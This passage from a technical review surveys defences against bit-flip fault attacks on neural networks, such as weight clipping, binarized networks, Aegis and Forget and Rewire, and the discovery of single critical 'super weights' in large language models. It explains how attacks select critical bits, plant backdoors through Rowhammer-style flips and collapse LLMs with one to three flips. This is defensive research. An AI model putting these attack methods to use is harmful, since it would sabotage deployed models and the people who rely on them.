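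Without diffusion, a flip in any of the other seven weights shifts the output by 0.512. With diffusion, it also shifts the output by 1.09, because part of the error reaches the weight with the large activation. Diffusion cuts the largest effect of a flip by almost four fifths, so an attacker no longer gains by choosing which of the eight weights to flip. The average effect across the eight weights is unchanged, so diffusion does not reduce the average error from random faults. If all eight activations were equal, diffusion would change neither the largest effect nor the average.

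The reconstruction also introduces its own error, since the rebuilt weights differ slightly from the ones training would otherwise have chosen. Sharing the error among the eight weights in a group helps little if they all multiply large activations.

### Clipping weights during training

Stutz and colleagues worked on chips that save energy by running their memory at low voltage, which causes random bit errors. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020), they combined a more robust form of quantization with weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a chosen limit during training. A low limit makes the quantization scale small, so flipping a bit changes a weight by a smaller amount.

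A short step is not enough by itself. Suppose a class's score is the sum of 20 inputs of 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.5, for a total of 10. A sign flip shifts the score by about 0.5, or 5%. Dividing every weight by five reduces the shift to 0.1, but it also reduces the score to 2, so the shift is still 5%. If the competing scores shrink in the same proportion, the flip is just as likely to change the decision.

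*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), the extended version of the work, explains that the training loss is why clipping spreads sensitivity across the weights as well as shrinking the change each flip can make. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the score of the correct class rises further above the others. Training therefore favours large differences in score even when every weight must be small, and the network can produce them only by using more of its weights. With weights limited to 0.1, a score of 10 needs at least 100 inputs of 1 instead of 20, and a flip then shifts the score by about 1%.

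Stutz and colleagues add random bit-error training. At each step they flip random bits in the quantized weights, compute the gradient with those errors in place, and apply the update to an intact floating-point copy of the weights. Earlier work had trained on one chip's fixed error pattern. Changing the errors at every step prepares the network for other chips and voltages, and a network trained for one bit error rate should also withstand lower rates.

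Random bit-error training resembles the 1990s practice of training with faults and noise, but its disturbances are the size of real bit flips. Both it and clipping require training the network. The main measure of success is the average test error at a given bit error rate, which reflects protection against random faults rather than against an attacker with a fixed flip budget. The extended version also trains on adversarially chosen bit errors, an approach that had failed for Rakin and colleagues when they flipped one bit per batch in an ordinary quantized network.

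### Binary activations and wider layers

A binary network can also restrict its activations to +1 and −1, which removes most of the differences that remain when only the weights are binary. *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), first circulated in 2021, binarizes the weights of every layer and the inputs of every layer except the first and last.

In the three-part formula for sensitivity, binary activations make the activation factor 1 for every weight, and a shared scale makes every flip step 2s. On a given input, weights in a linear layer can then differ in sensitivity only if the outputs they feed differ in importance. An attacker has no outlier channel to target, and a single flip in a sum of 1,000 terms changes the sum by only two units.

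Binarising a network lowers its accuracy. A ResNet-20 with 8-bit weights classified 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, one with binary weights 89.0%, and one with binary weights and activations 82.3%. To recover the lost accuracy, Rakin, Yang and colleagues widen the network during training, adding channels only where they are useful. Each possible output channel of a layer has a trainable switch that excludes the channel from the computation while the switch is 0. The network starts at its normal width and gains a channel when that channel's switch first turns to 1. Once the network's shape has settled, a second stage of training discards the unused channels and retrains the rest without switches.

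Widening a network adds little protection without binarization. It took 28 bit flips to break an ordinary 8-bit ResNet-20, 30 to break one twice as wide, and 36 to break one four times as wide.

### How many flips the hardened networks withstood

Rakin, Yang and colleagues compared the defences on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, counting the bit flips that reduced accuracy to about 10%. Storage is relative to the network with binary weights.

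| Version of ResNet-20 | Accuracy before attack | Flips needed | Storage | What the defence requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit | 91.71% | 20 | 8 | – |
| Piecewise clustering | 90.02% | 42 | 8 | Training with a penalty |
| Larger capacity | 93.7% | 49 | 16 | Training a larger network |
| Weight reconstruction | 88.79% | 79 | 8 | Rebuilding weights when the model runs |
| Binary weights | 89.01% | 89 | 1 | Training from scratch |
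| RA-BNN | 90.18% | 1,150 | 7 | Two-stage training from scratch |

With binary weights, the attack needed 4.5 times as many bit flips here. He and colleagues had reported much larger gains for their countermeasures, 19.3 times on ResNet-20 and 480.1 times on VGG-11. In the RA-BNN tests on other networks, binary weights raised the number of flips needed from 17 to 157 on a ResNet-18, but only from 34 to 48 on a small VGG network. The gains range from 1.4 to 480 times, so a designer has no typical figure to rely on for a new network. Rakin, Yang and colleagues report the most successful of three attack runs, which is the right choice for a defence but makes their figures harder to compare with averages.

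Clustering was less effective in tests with other attacks. *ZeBRA*, an attack that needs no real data, did more damage to clustered ResNet-20 networks than the standard search did. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) found that clustering did not protect a ResNet-32 from a general loss of accuracy or from targeted misclassification.

RA-BNN's much larger gain comes mostly from its binary activations. A ResNet-20 with binary weights and activations but no added width withstood 1,080 flips, twelve times as many as with binary weights alone. Widening this network increased that number by only 70 but raised accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

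Widening also added considerable protection on larger networks. The small VGG network with binary weights and activations collapsed after 1,969 flips, while its widened version still classified 80.4% of pictures correctly after 5,000, down from 91.8% before the attack. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, 5,000 flips reduced the binary network's accuracy from 51.9% to 4.3% and the widened one's from 60.9% to 37.1%. The ordinary 8-bit network started at 69.1% and collapsed after 13 flips.

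Rakin, Yang and colleagues overstate the result when they describe this as completely defeating the attack. They reason that 5,000 flips would take about seven months with a Rowhammer technique that took 95 hours to make 91. But a classifier that loses 24 percentage points of accuracy is badly damaged, even if it has not collapsed, and the widened network is 8 points less accurate before any attack.

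The flip counts may also overstate the robustness of networks with binary activations. The function that turns a number into +1 or −1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so its true gradient can't guide a search. Training uses an approximate gradient instead, and a gradient-guided attack needs one too. If the approximation ranks the bits poorly, the attack will waste flips, and some of the apparent robustness will be due to the poor search rather than the network. An attack that tested flips in these networks without using gradients could show how much.

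### When the attacker wants one wrong answer

A network that resists general collapse may still be easy to force into one particular error. An attacker may prefer this, since a model with otherwise normal accuracy arouses less suspicion. Different weights matter for this kind of attack. Hong and colleagues estimated that almost 1.2 million weights in a floating-point AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 could cause general damage with a single bit flip. About 8,000 could move a chosen picture from one particular class to another while keeping the overall relative accuracy drop below 5%.

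Wang and colleagues tested a binarized network against TBT, an attack that plants a backdoor. After the attack, the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, a pattern designed by the attacker, which makes it output the class the attacker chose. Although binarization had made general damage to the network harder, TBT needed only 50 bit flips to reach a similar success rate on the binarized network, compared with 206 on the ordinary one.

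The way TBT works may explain this. It changes only the final layer, where each class has its own weights. It finds the neurons with the most influence on the target class, designs a trigger that drives them to high values, and then changes the weights that connect them to that class. Because the attacker controls the activations through the trigger, it matters little how evenly the network spreads its computation on ordinary images. The changes also don't have to pass through later layers or affect any other class.

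Binary storage may also let an attacker change a weight with fewer flips. Moving an 8-bit weight from 5 to 100 takes three flips, because the two integers differ in three bits, while reversing a binary weight takes one. Both reasons are inferences from the design of the attack. Measuring how much each contributes would require a test that varies the storage format and the spread of importance separately.

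Binarization makes some targeted attacks harder. *T-BFA* (2020) describes attacks that redirect inputs to a chosen class by flipping bits throughout the network. They needed about twice as many flips on a clustered network and five times as many on a binary one, but still succeeded more than 97% of the time with at most a few tens of flips. Rakin, Yang and colleagues tested a version that sends every input to a single class. On a ResNet-18, it needed 20 flips with 8-bit weights, 145 with binary weights and 4,230 with RA-BNN. This attack ruins the network's overall accuracy, so a defence against general damage should help against it. Such a defence is of little use against a backdoor, which preserves overall accuracy.

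For attacks on a single image, *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) found that clustering and doubling the network's width both raised the number of bit flips needed, and that clustering raised it more. The paper's attack still succeeded every time against both defences. Clustering also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 91.01%.

Binarization blocked the backdoor attack in *Don't Knock!* by shrinking the network. The attack can flip only one bit in each memory page, or fixed-size block, that the model occupies. This limited it to 65 flips in the binary network, too few to plant the backdoor. The protection is unrelated to sensitivity and would disappear if a fault technique could flip several bits in the same page.

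Wang and colleagues designed Aegis specifically to defend against targeted attacks. It leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches small extra classifiers, called exits, to hidden layers, so the network can classify an input at any of several depths. Many inputs never reach the final layer, which TBT alters. To stop an attacker from targeting the most-used exit instead, Aegis randomly chooses which exits are available for each input. Wang and colleagues also trained the exits with simulated bit flips in the layers below them.

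In tests on ResNet-32 and VGG-16 with four image datasets, ProFlip, a backdoor attack that can alter any layer, needed 35 times as many flips to reach a similar success rate as it did without the defence. An attack that targets single images succeeded less than 4% of the time with about as many flips as it had used on undefended networks. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every detail of the defence except the random numbers it draws while running, so the protection depends on those numbers being unpredictable.

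## Forget and Rewire, 2024: sharing a critical weight's work with idle connections

Most of the defences from 2019 to 2023 required training the network in a special way. This is often impractical for transformers, the networks behind modern language models and many recent image classifiers, because large ones are expensive to train and many users download a model that someone else trained. Forget and Rewire, which Nazari and colleagues presented in 2024, modifies a trained transformer without training it further.

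Transformers consist mostly of linear layers, grouped into attention blocks, which combine information from different positions in a text or image, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Nazari and colleagues tested a version of the language model RoBERTa-large used to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They sampled 100 weights per layer and checked whether flipping a single bit could change the model's answer. The most vulnerable weights were in the two linear layers of each feed-forward block. They also found many neurons whose activations stayed near zero and barely affected the output. Forget and Rewire uses the connections from these idle neurons to take over part of the critical weights' work.

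### The procedure

The developer repeats six steps:

1. Run a batch of labelled examples through the model, compute the gradients, and pick the weight with the largest one. This is the critical weight.
2. Find an input to the same layer whose activation stays at or near zero on the batch.
3. Disconnect that input from the output that the critical weight feeds. This is the "forget" step.
4. Overwrite the weight on the freed connection with a copy of the critical weight.
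5. Divide the activation that used to reach the critical weight, and send equal shares to the original and the copy. This is the "rewire" step.
6. Recompute the gradients, measure the accuracy, simulate an attack, and start again with the weight that now has the largest gradient.

The developer stops when the model withstands enough flips or begins to lose too much accuracy. The developer has to recompute the gradients after each rewiring because the ranking changes.

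The division factor determines how finely the method divides the activation. With a factor of 2, the original connection and one copy each receive half. With a factor of 5, the original and four copies each receive a fifth, which uses four idle connections. But Nazari and colleagues do not use the term consistently. Their worked example uses one idle neuron for a factor of 2, while one of their attack tests uses one idle neuron for a factor of 1. A factor of 5 in that test could therefore mean five shares or six.

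The number of idle connections limits how much the method can share. Nazari and colleagues compare these connections to the least useful parts of a network, which pruning deletes to make the network smaller. They say pruning can typically remove 10 to 15% of the neurons in a linear layer without harming accuracy.

### An example with three inputs

Nazari and colleagues illustrate the method, in symbols, with three inputs that feed one output. Suppose the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 4, 0 and 3, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The output is

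4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 + 3 × (−0.2) = 1.4

All three weights feed the same output and have the same flip step, so their sensitivities are proportional to their inputs: 4, 0 and 3. The critical weight is w₁, and x₂ is idle. The method disconnects x₂, changes w₂ from 0.3 to 0.5, and sends half of x₁ to each copy:

2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 1.4

The output is still 1.4, but the sensitivities are now 2, 2 and 3. With the same flip step of 0.512 as before, flipping the sign bit of w₁ now shifts the output by 1.024, down from 2.048. An attacker who follows the gradient will start with w₃ instead, where a sign flip shifts the output by 1.536.

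The method works against bit flips in quantized weights because it divides the activation and leaves the weight at full size. The 1990s method of copying units halved the outgoing weights instead, which does not by itself reduce the damage from bit flips in those weights.

A practical drawback of dividing activations is that the layer needs custom code. In an ordinary linear layer, every output receives the same list of inputs, so a computer can calculate all the outputs with one fast matrix multiplication. After the rewiring, this output receives half of x₁ where the other outputs still receive x₂.

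Rewiring should also reduce the damage from random flips. By the earlier formula, the expected squared error is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs, which falls from 4² + 0² + 3² = 25 to 2² + 2² + 3² = 17. Nazari and colleagues say the method improves resistance to random attacks but report no tests with random flips. Liu and Chen later ran such tests on four language models and saw no failures with the method in place.

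The gain is smaller against a targeted attack, because the largest sensitivity falls only from 4 to 3. Raising the division factor would not lower it further, because that only divides x₁ more finely and leaves w₃ at 3. To lower it, the method must also share w₃, which takes another idle connection and makes the sensitivities 2, 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The total stays at 7, so with four connections the largest cannot fall below 1.75.

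Like other kinds of spreading, halving an activation helps only if something limits how much a flip can change a weight, as quantization does. Nazari and colleagues describe weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers but do not state how the attacked models stored theirs. They exclude single flips that cause complete failure, often with invalid numbers in the output, because such failures are easy to detect and attackers tend to avoid them. That may be true of attackers who want to stay unnoticed, but the reasoning does not cover accidental flips or attackers who only want to stop the model from working.

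### When the idle input is not exactly zero

Rewiring preserves the output only if the disconnected input is exactly zero. Otherwise, the output loses the product of that input and the overwritten weight. If x₂ were 0.1 in the example, the output would be 1.43 before rewiring and 1.40 after, an error of 0.03.

One such error is negligible, but many can add up. In a layer with 512 inputs, rewiring 15% of the connections to an output removes about 77 terms from its sum. If each term is 0.03 in size, the total error is about 0.26 if the signs are random and 2.3 if all the signs match.

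How often an activation is exactly zero depends largely on the activation function. Many transformers replace ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU, which turn negative numbers into small negative ones instead of zero. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that switching two networks from GELU to ReLU raised the share of activations that were exactly zero from 2.6% to 70% in one and from 1.5% to 74% in the other. In the language models of *Stochastic activations* (2025), the share was 0.0002% with SiLU and 94.8% with ReLU. In most transformers with the smoother functions, Forget and Rewire therefore has to use inputs that are only nearly idle.

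An input also has to stay idle on new examples, because the rewiring is permanent. If x₂ is zero throughout the developer's batch but reaches 2 on some other image, the output loses 0.6 on that image. Nazari and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on the batch, and that it fell less when the batch was more varied. They warn that varied batches could also weaken the defence against attacks on a particular class, probably because that class's weights rank lower on mixed data.

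The published algorithm adds another risk because it picks the connections with the smallest gradients as idle. Gradients on different examples can cancel, so such a connection may still have an active input, and overwriting its weight would then remove something the model uses.

Even so, the largest measured loss of accuracy was only 1.97 percentage points, for a vision transformer on ImageNet. (A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.) On CIFAR-10 the loss was 1.14 points, close to the 1.26 that Nazari and colleagues list for Aegis and the 1.0 for NeuroPots. On a CIFAR-100 model, they also tested rewiring between 1 and 30% of the weights in each layer and varied the division factor from 1 to 10. Accuracy fell as either setting rose, because both use more connections and the method eventually has to overwrite some that matter.

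### How many flips each attacker needed

Nazari and colleagues attacked three small vision transformers they had built, with one layer for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. The basic attacker has only an undefended copy of the model, the expert also has the defended model's gradients, and the oracle knows the rewiring as well.

| Model | Attacker | Flips without defence | Flips with defence | Ratio |
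|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Basic | 75 | 282 | 3.8 |
| MNIST | Expert | 38 | 99 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Basic | 112 | 371 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Expert | 86 | 210 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Basic | 108 | 562 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Expert | 89 | 370 | 4.2 |

The attacks on each model caused similar damage, lowering accuracy by about 32 percentage points on MNIST, 36 on CIFAR-10 and 28 on CIFAR-100. The basic attacker needed more flips even without the defence, so the ratios are a better guide to the method's effect than the raw counts. The ratios were highest for the CIFAR-100 model, which is the largest of the three and has the hardest task. Three models are too few to tell whether size or task difficulty made the difference.

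A separate test counted the flips the oracle attacker needed to lower accuracy by more than 10%. With 15% of the weights in each layer rewired and a division factor of 5, the attacker needed 1.68 times as many flips as on an undefended model. Nazari and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 1.83% for the same division factor, but with only 10% of the weights rewired. Because accuracy falls as more weights are rewired, the 15% version probably lost more accuracy.

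They also compared Forget and Rewire with dropout and pruning, using 10% damage as the threshold and rewiring 10% of the weights in each layer. These are the average numbers of flips:

| Training and pruning | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| 20% dropout | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| 20% dropout, then 20% pruning | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Forget and Rewire alone | 46 | 51 | 58 |
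| Forget and Rewire with dropout | 47 | 53 | 61 |
| Forget and Rewire with dropout and pruning | 39 | 48 | 56 |

Forget and Rewire alone multiplied the number of flips by 3.1 to 3.5. Dropout added at most one flip to the undefended models, well within the standard deviations of 4 to 7 flips. Hong and colleagues had found a similarly small effect in floating-point networks. Pruning, which removes connections that Forget and Rewire could have used, lowered the counts slightly. The method still worked well on pruned models, so they evidently had enough nearly idle connections left.

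The paper's summaries do not match these results. In the abstract, Nazari and colleagues write that the method reduces the success rate of attacks by 1.4 to 4.2 times. In the introduction, they write that oracle and basic attackers need 1.6 to 4 times as many flips. The individual results measure the number of flips, not how often attacks succeed, and range from 1.68 to 5.2 times.

When attackers do not know the configuration, the increase is similar to the 4.5-fold gain from binary weights in the earlier ResNet-20 comparison, but far below the gain from RA-BNN. Forget and Rewire achieves this increase without retraining. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different networks and attacks.

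### Are the critical weights hidden?

In their conference slides, Nazari and colleagues list two benefits of rewiring. It conceals the critical weights by lowering their gradients, and it shares their work so that an attacker has to hit the copies too. The evidence for sharing is stronger than for concealment.

Nazari and colleagues measure concealment as the share of an attack's target weights that the defence has rewired. They report averages of 92% for the basic attacker, 83% for the expert and 77% for the oracle. A rewired weight counts as concealed even if the attack flips it, so these percentages mean that the developer predicted most of the attacker's targets, not that the attacker failed to find them.

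Lower gradients also don't hide which weights are most damaging to flip. In the three-input example, the gradient correctly ranks w₃ above w₁ after the rewiring, because a flip in w₃ now does more damage. An expert attacker who follows this ranking is making the best available choice. The basic attacker, however, follows an outdated ranking, and many of its flips hit weights that now have copies.

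The defence can, however, hide which weights are copies of one another. Progressive bit search tries one flip at a time, so it may miss a group of copies that causes serious damage only when all of them change. The oracle attacker knows the groups, which may be why its flip count rose only 1.68-fold, while the expert's rose 2.4- to 4.2-fold. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two results come from tests with different levels of damage, but the gap suggests that a good part of the protection depends on secrecy.

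Nazari and colleagues consider the oracle attacker very rare. They plan to keep the rewiring configuration in secure on-chip memory, and they think an attacker would need access like that of a malicious cloud provider to obtain it. They also argue that knowing the configuration would not help much, because the attacker would still have to hit all or most of the copies. The 1.68-fold increase somewhat supports this argument.

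### How much does sharing help?

Unlike concealment, sharing does not depend on secrecy. In the three-input example, halving the activation halves the damage from flipping w₁ even if the attacker knows about the copy. The test with the oracle attacker is the best evidence that sharing also makes a whole network harder to attack.

With a division factor of 5, an attacker needs at least five flips to do the damage that one flip in the critical weight did before. The overall increase in flips can still be as low as 1.68 times, because the attacker can target other sensitive weights that have no copies. In the three-input example, the largest shift from one flip fell from 2.048 to 1.536. If other outputs have weights as sensitive as w₃, an attacker who uses those needs only about a third more flips for the same total shift, whatever the division factor.

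In tests with the basic attacker, the number of flips grew roughly with the square of the share of weights that the method rewired. Rewiring more weights also lowers accuracy further, so a developer cannot keep increasing the share.

The 1.68-fold increase is not a guaranteed minimum. Nazari and colleagues do not explain how their oracle attack used the configuration, and a better attack might need fewer flips. Liu and Chen later took three single-bit flips that each ruined a language model and found that an attacker who knew the rewiring could reproduce them with one to six bit changes. The original tests also used only gradient-based searches, and Nazari and colleagues leave gradient-free attacks to future work.

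### Storage, speed and preparation time

Nazari and colleagues measured the overhead on the three small models and on two larger ones, the ImageNet vision transformer and a version of the language model BERT-large.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy loss (points) | Extra storage | Extra running time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.19 million | 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.57 million | 1.14 | 3.3% | 0.3% | 22 hours |
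| CIFAR-100 | 19.07 million | 1.35 | 5.1% | 0.1% | 65 hours |
| ImageNet | 86.56 million | 1.97 | 9.3% | 2.5% | 184 hours |
| BERT-large (Yelp reviews) | 334 million | 1.82 | 8.9% | 1.1% | 237 hours |

The preparation is done only once, but 237 hours is almost ten days, for a model that is small by current standards. The repeated gradient calculations probably take up much of that time. Rewiring 15% of the ImageNet model's weights in 184 hours would require processing about 20 weights a second, so in practice each gradient calculation was presumably used for many weights, although the written procedure handles them one at a time.

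The extra storage holds the rewiring configuration. It takes less space than error-correcting codes for every weight bit would, but it may not fit easily into secure on-chip memory. If the ImageNet model stores its weights as 32-bit numbers, 9.3% of its size is about 32 megabytes.

The effect on speed depends on the software and the device. On a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded systems, the running time rose by 4 to 6%. In *FaRAccel*, Nazari, Saber Latibari and colleagues (2025) reported larger slowdowns for vision transformers with the same three designs. With 15% of the inputs rewired, the MNIST model ran 6 to 7% slower, the CIFAR-10 model 9 to 11% and the CIFAR-100 model 12 to 15%, depending on the division factor. The matrix multiplication alone took 42 to 61% longer. Their hardware accelerator cut the slowdown of the complete models to at most 1%.

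However, the accelerator may weaken the protection. To avoid dividing activations while the model runs, it stores copies of the shared weights that the developer has already multiplied by a half or a third. In the three-input example, each copy would be 0.25 and have to multiply the full input of 4 to keep the output at 1.4. The gradients would be proportional to 4, 4 and 3 instead of 2, 2 and 3, so the shared weights would again rank first. With 8-bit weights and the same scale, a sign flip in either copy would do as much damage as before the defence. The accelerator uses 16-bit floating-point weights, for which the error from an exponent flip depends on the weight's size, so halving a weight can still reduce the damage. The paper states that the accelerator preserves the method's robustness but reports no bit-flip tests of it.

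### Manipulated inputs and larger models

Rewiring can also change how easily manipulated images fool a model, although Forget and Rewire is not a defence against them. Nazari and colleagues took 100 random images for each of their three small models and repeatedly nudged the pixels in the direction that raised the loss. With only a few weights rewired, this attack needed slightly more steps to fool the model than it did on the original, but at higher rewiring rates it needed fewer. The effect was weaker on the larger models.

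Nazari and colleagues suggest that rewiring may help disturbances spread through the network, but the three-input example does not show how sharing alone could do this. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.05 both before and after the rewiring, because the changes in the two half-sized activations add up to the original change. The disconnected inputs may be a better explanation. A model that has lost many small contributions may make less confident predictions, so a smaller change to the image is enough to alter them. Testing this would require comparing rewired models with models in which the same connections are only removed.

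The main limitation of the original tests is model size. The results by attacker and the comparison with dropout and pruning all come from the three small image classifiers, the largest of which has 19 million weights. For the ImageNet transformer and BERT-large, Nazari and colleagues report accuracy and overhead but no flip counts. The paper presents the method as a defence for large language models, but its results do not show how well it protects them. In later tests, Liu and Chen, who rewired a much smaller share of the weights to limit the overhead, pushed all eight of their language models past the damage threshold within 46 guided flips. When Rahaman and Bhunia compared several defences, every one without an error-correcting code, including Forget and Rewire, let accuracy fall to chance within 50 to 100 flips.

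## Single critical weights in large language models, 2024 to 2026

Many researchers expected the billions of weights in language models to make them safer from bit-flip attacks, since no single weight should matter much among so many. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) describes this as an earlier assumption and cites an experiment that seemed to confirm it. An attack restricted to sign bits flipped 500 of them in Qwen-1.8B, which has 1.8 billion floating-point weights, and the model still judged the sentiment of 94% of test sentences correctly.

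### Removing one weight out of seven billion

Research on compression produced strong evidence against the assumption. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied which weights quantization has to preserve. They found one weight in Llama-7B that ruined the model when set to zero, and called it a super weight.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
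|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, the large activation it produces restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone does not identify it. Yu and colleagues looked for a weight that connects two unusually large activations. Each feed-forward block ends in a linear layer called the down projection. When a huge input to this layer is multiplied by a large weight, the product dominates the output, so running a single prompt reveals both the large input and the large output. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions did not change their positions.

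Removing Llama-7B's super weight makes the model more likely to predict common words with little content. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the weight was removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the published super weights from five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The apparent damage therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

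They also removed the two largest down-projection weights from each of five other models and saw no effect. This test can't establish their conclusion that the phenomenon is not universal, because in those five models they chose the weights by size, which Yu and colleagues had already shown to be a poor way to find critical weights.

Flipping a small weight's sign bit also changes the weight far more than removing it does, so a weight that can be removed harmlessly can still be dangerous to flip. Guo and colleagues found 52 bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the five unaffected models, that could each push accuracy below chance when flipped alone.

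### How a few channels grow so large

A super weight affects the model partly through the activation it produces. Restoring that activation recovered about 42% of the accuracy Llama-7B had lost. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had described such activations a few months earlier in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token, and every block adds its output to that list. For a short sentence, the hidden states in the middle of LLaMA2-7B contained about 40,000 numbers in total. At most four were massive, and the largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

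Massive activations appear in the same few channels whatever the text, usually on tokens with little meaning, such as the first token or a full stop. Sun and colleagues found that setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their average values left it unchanged. The model evidently uses these activations as constants. Later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry them, which in effect adds a fixed term to the attention output. Models that Sun and colleagues trained with explicit constants for this purpose did not develop massive activations.

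*House of Cards* (2024) traced the large values to the inside of an early feed-forward block, and Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, explain how the block produces them. The block multiplies its input by two separate sets of weights, applies the SiLU function to one result, and multiplies that by the other. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so when one input channel is large, both factors grow in proportion to it and their product grows with its square. If both weights are 1, an input of 1 gives about 0.73, while an input of 8.8 gives about 77, roughly a hundred times as much.

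Mao and colleagues measured the value of 8.8 in one input channel of a block in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where every other input was below 2. The down projection then turned the product into output activations of up to about 400. To check that this channel was the trigger, they fed the block random numbers. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was in the trigger channel, but not when it was in either of two other channels. They found a trigger channel in all six models they examined, which have 1 to 32 billion weights.

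Shortcut connections carry the massive value through the middle layers. Before each attention or feed-forward block, the model normalizes the hidden state by dividing every channel by the root mean square of all channels. This limits the massive value but preserves its ratio to the others. Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, one at 2,000 and the rest at 0.2. The root mean square is about 31, so the normalized values are 64 and 0.0064, before learned factors rescale each channel. If a sign flip changes a weight by 0.512, it shifts an output by about 33 when that weight multiplies the large channel and by about 0.003 when it multiplies any other.

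One outlier channel can make thousands of weights sensitive, because every output has its own weight for that channel. A random flip is then far more likely to hit one of these weights than to hit a single super weight. Liu and Chen later traced failures under random flips to one such channel.

Other channels have moderately large activations on most tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. Models differ in how much they depend on one channel. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B has one channel whose activations are up to five times as large as the next largest at every position, and that the model can only repeat itself when that channel is removed. Removing the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by only 4%.

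### Collapse after one to three flips

Attacks with real bit flips confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few weights. In *AttentionBreaker*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) flipped three bits in an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B and reduced its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 67.3% to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. The 2019 attack on ResNet-18 needed 13 flips, although that network has less than a five-hundredth as many weights.

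Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on MMLU and sentiment classification, and in most tests a single bit flip pushed accuracy below the level of guessing. One flip was enough in all 14 tests on 16-bit floating-point models, and in all 14 tests on 8-bit models when the attack could reach the values kept at high precision. When the attack could flip only 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. Gemma3-12B took five flips on one task and seven on the other, and Qwen3-4B took three on sentiment classification. These results are the best of three attack runs, each scored on 100 examples.

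The flipped weight always stayed within the ordinary range of its layer, so a check for extreme weights would have missed it. Such a check would catch the exponent flips that Hong and colleagues studied.

The larger of two Qwen3 models did not have fewer known critical bits. On MMLU, flipping any one of at least 15 bits could ruin the 16-bit Qwen3-4B, compared with at least 40 bits for Qwen3-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of these bits were in one layer, but Guo and colleagues still found 18 in other layers when they excluded it. Protecting only that layer would therefore leave the model vulnerable to a single flip.

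Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, found that sensitivity to single-bit flips varied widely between models. In each of three 8-bit models, they flipped 64 bits that AttentionBreaker's method had selected, one at a time. In Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half. In Gemma-2-2B, no flip cut it by as much as a tenth, although progressive bit search found three bits that halved it.

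They suggest that differences in activation outliers partly explain Gemma's resistance, but they did not test this. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), the next generation, Gemma 3, has activations above about 65,500, the largest value the float16 format can hold. Yet of the seven models whose 8-bit weights Guo and colleagues attacked, Gemma3-12B was the hardest to break. The size of a model's largest activations therefore doesn't predict its flip budget. Normalization may be one reason, since it limits how large the activations are when they reach the weights.

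### Attacks that use no gradients

A defence can slow progressive bit search by making gradients small or misleading, even if each flip remains just as harmful. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv describe an attack that such a defence would not slow, because the attack chooses which sign bits to flip from the stored weights alone, favouring large weights, without running the model. They tested it on 50 competition mathematics problems.

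| Model | Accuracy before | Chosen sign flips that reduced it to zero | Accuracy after random sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 2 | 70% after 27 flips |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 14 | 80% after 100 flips |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 32 | 92% after 100 flips |

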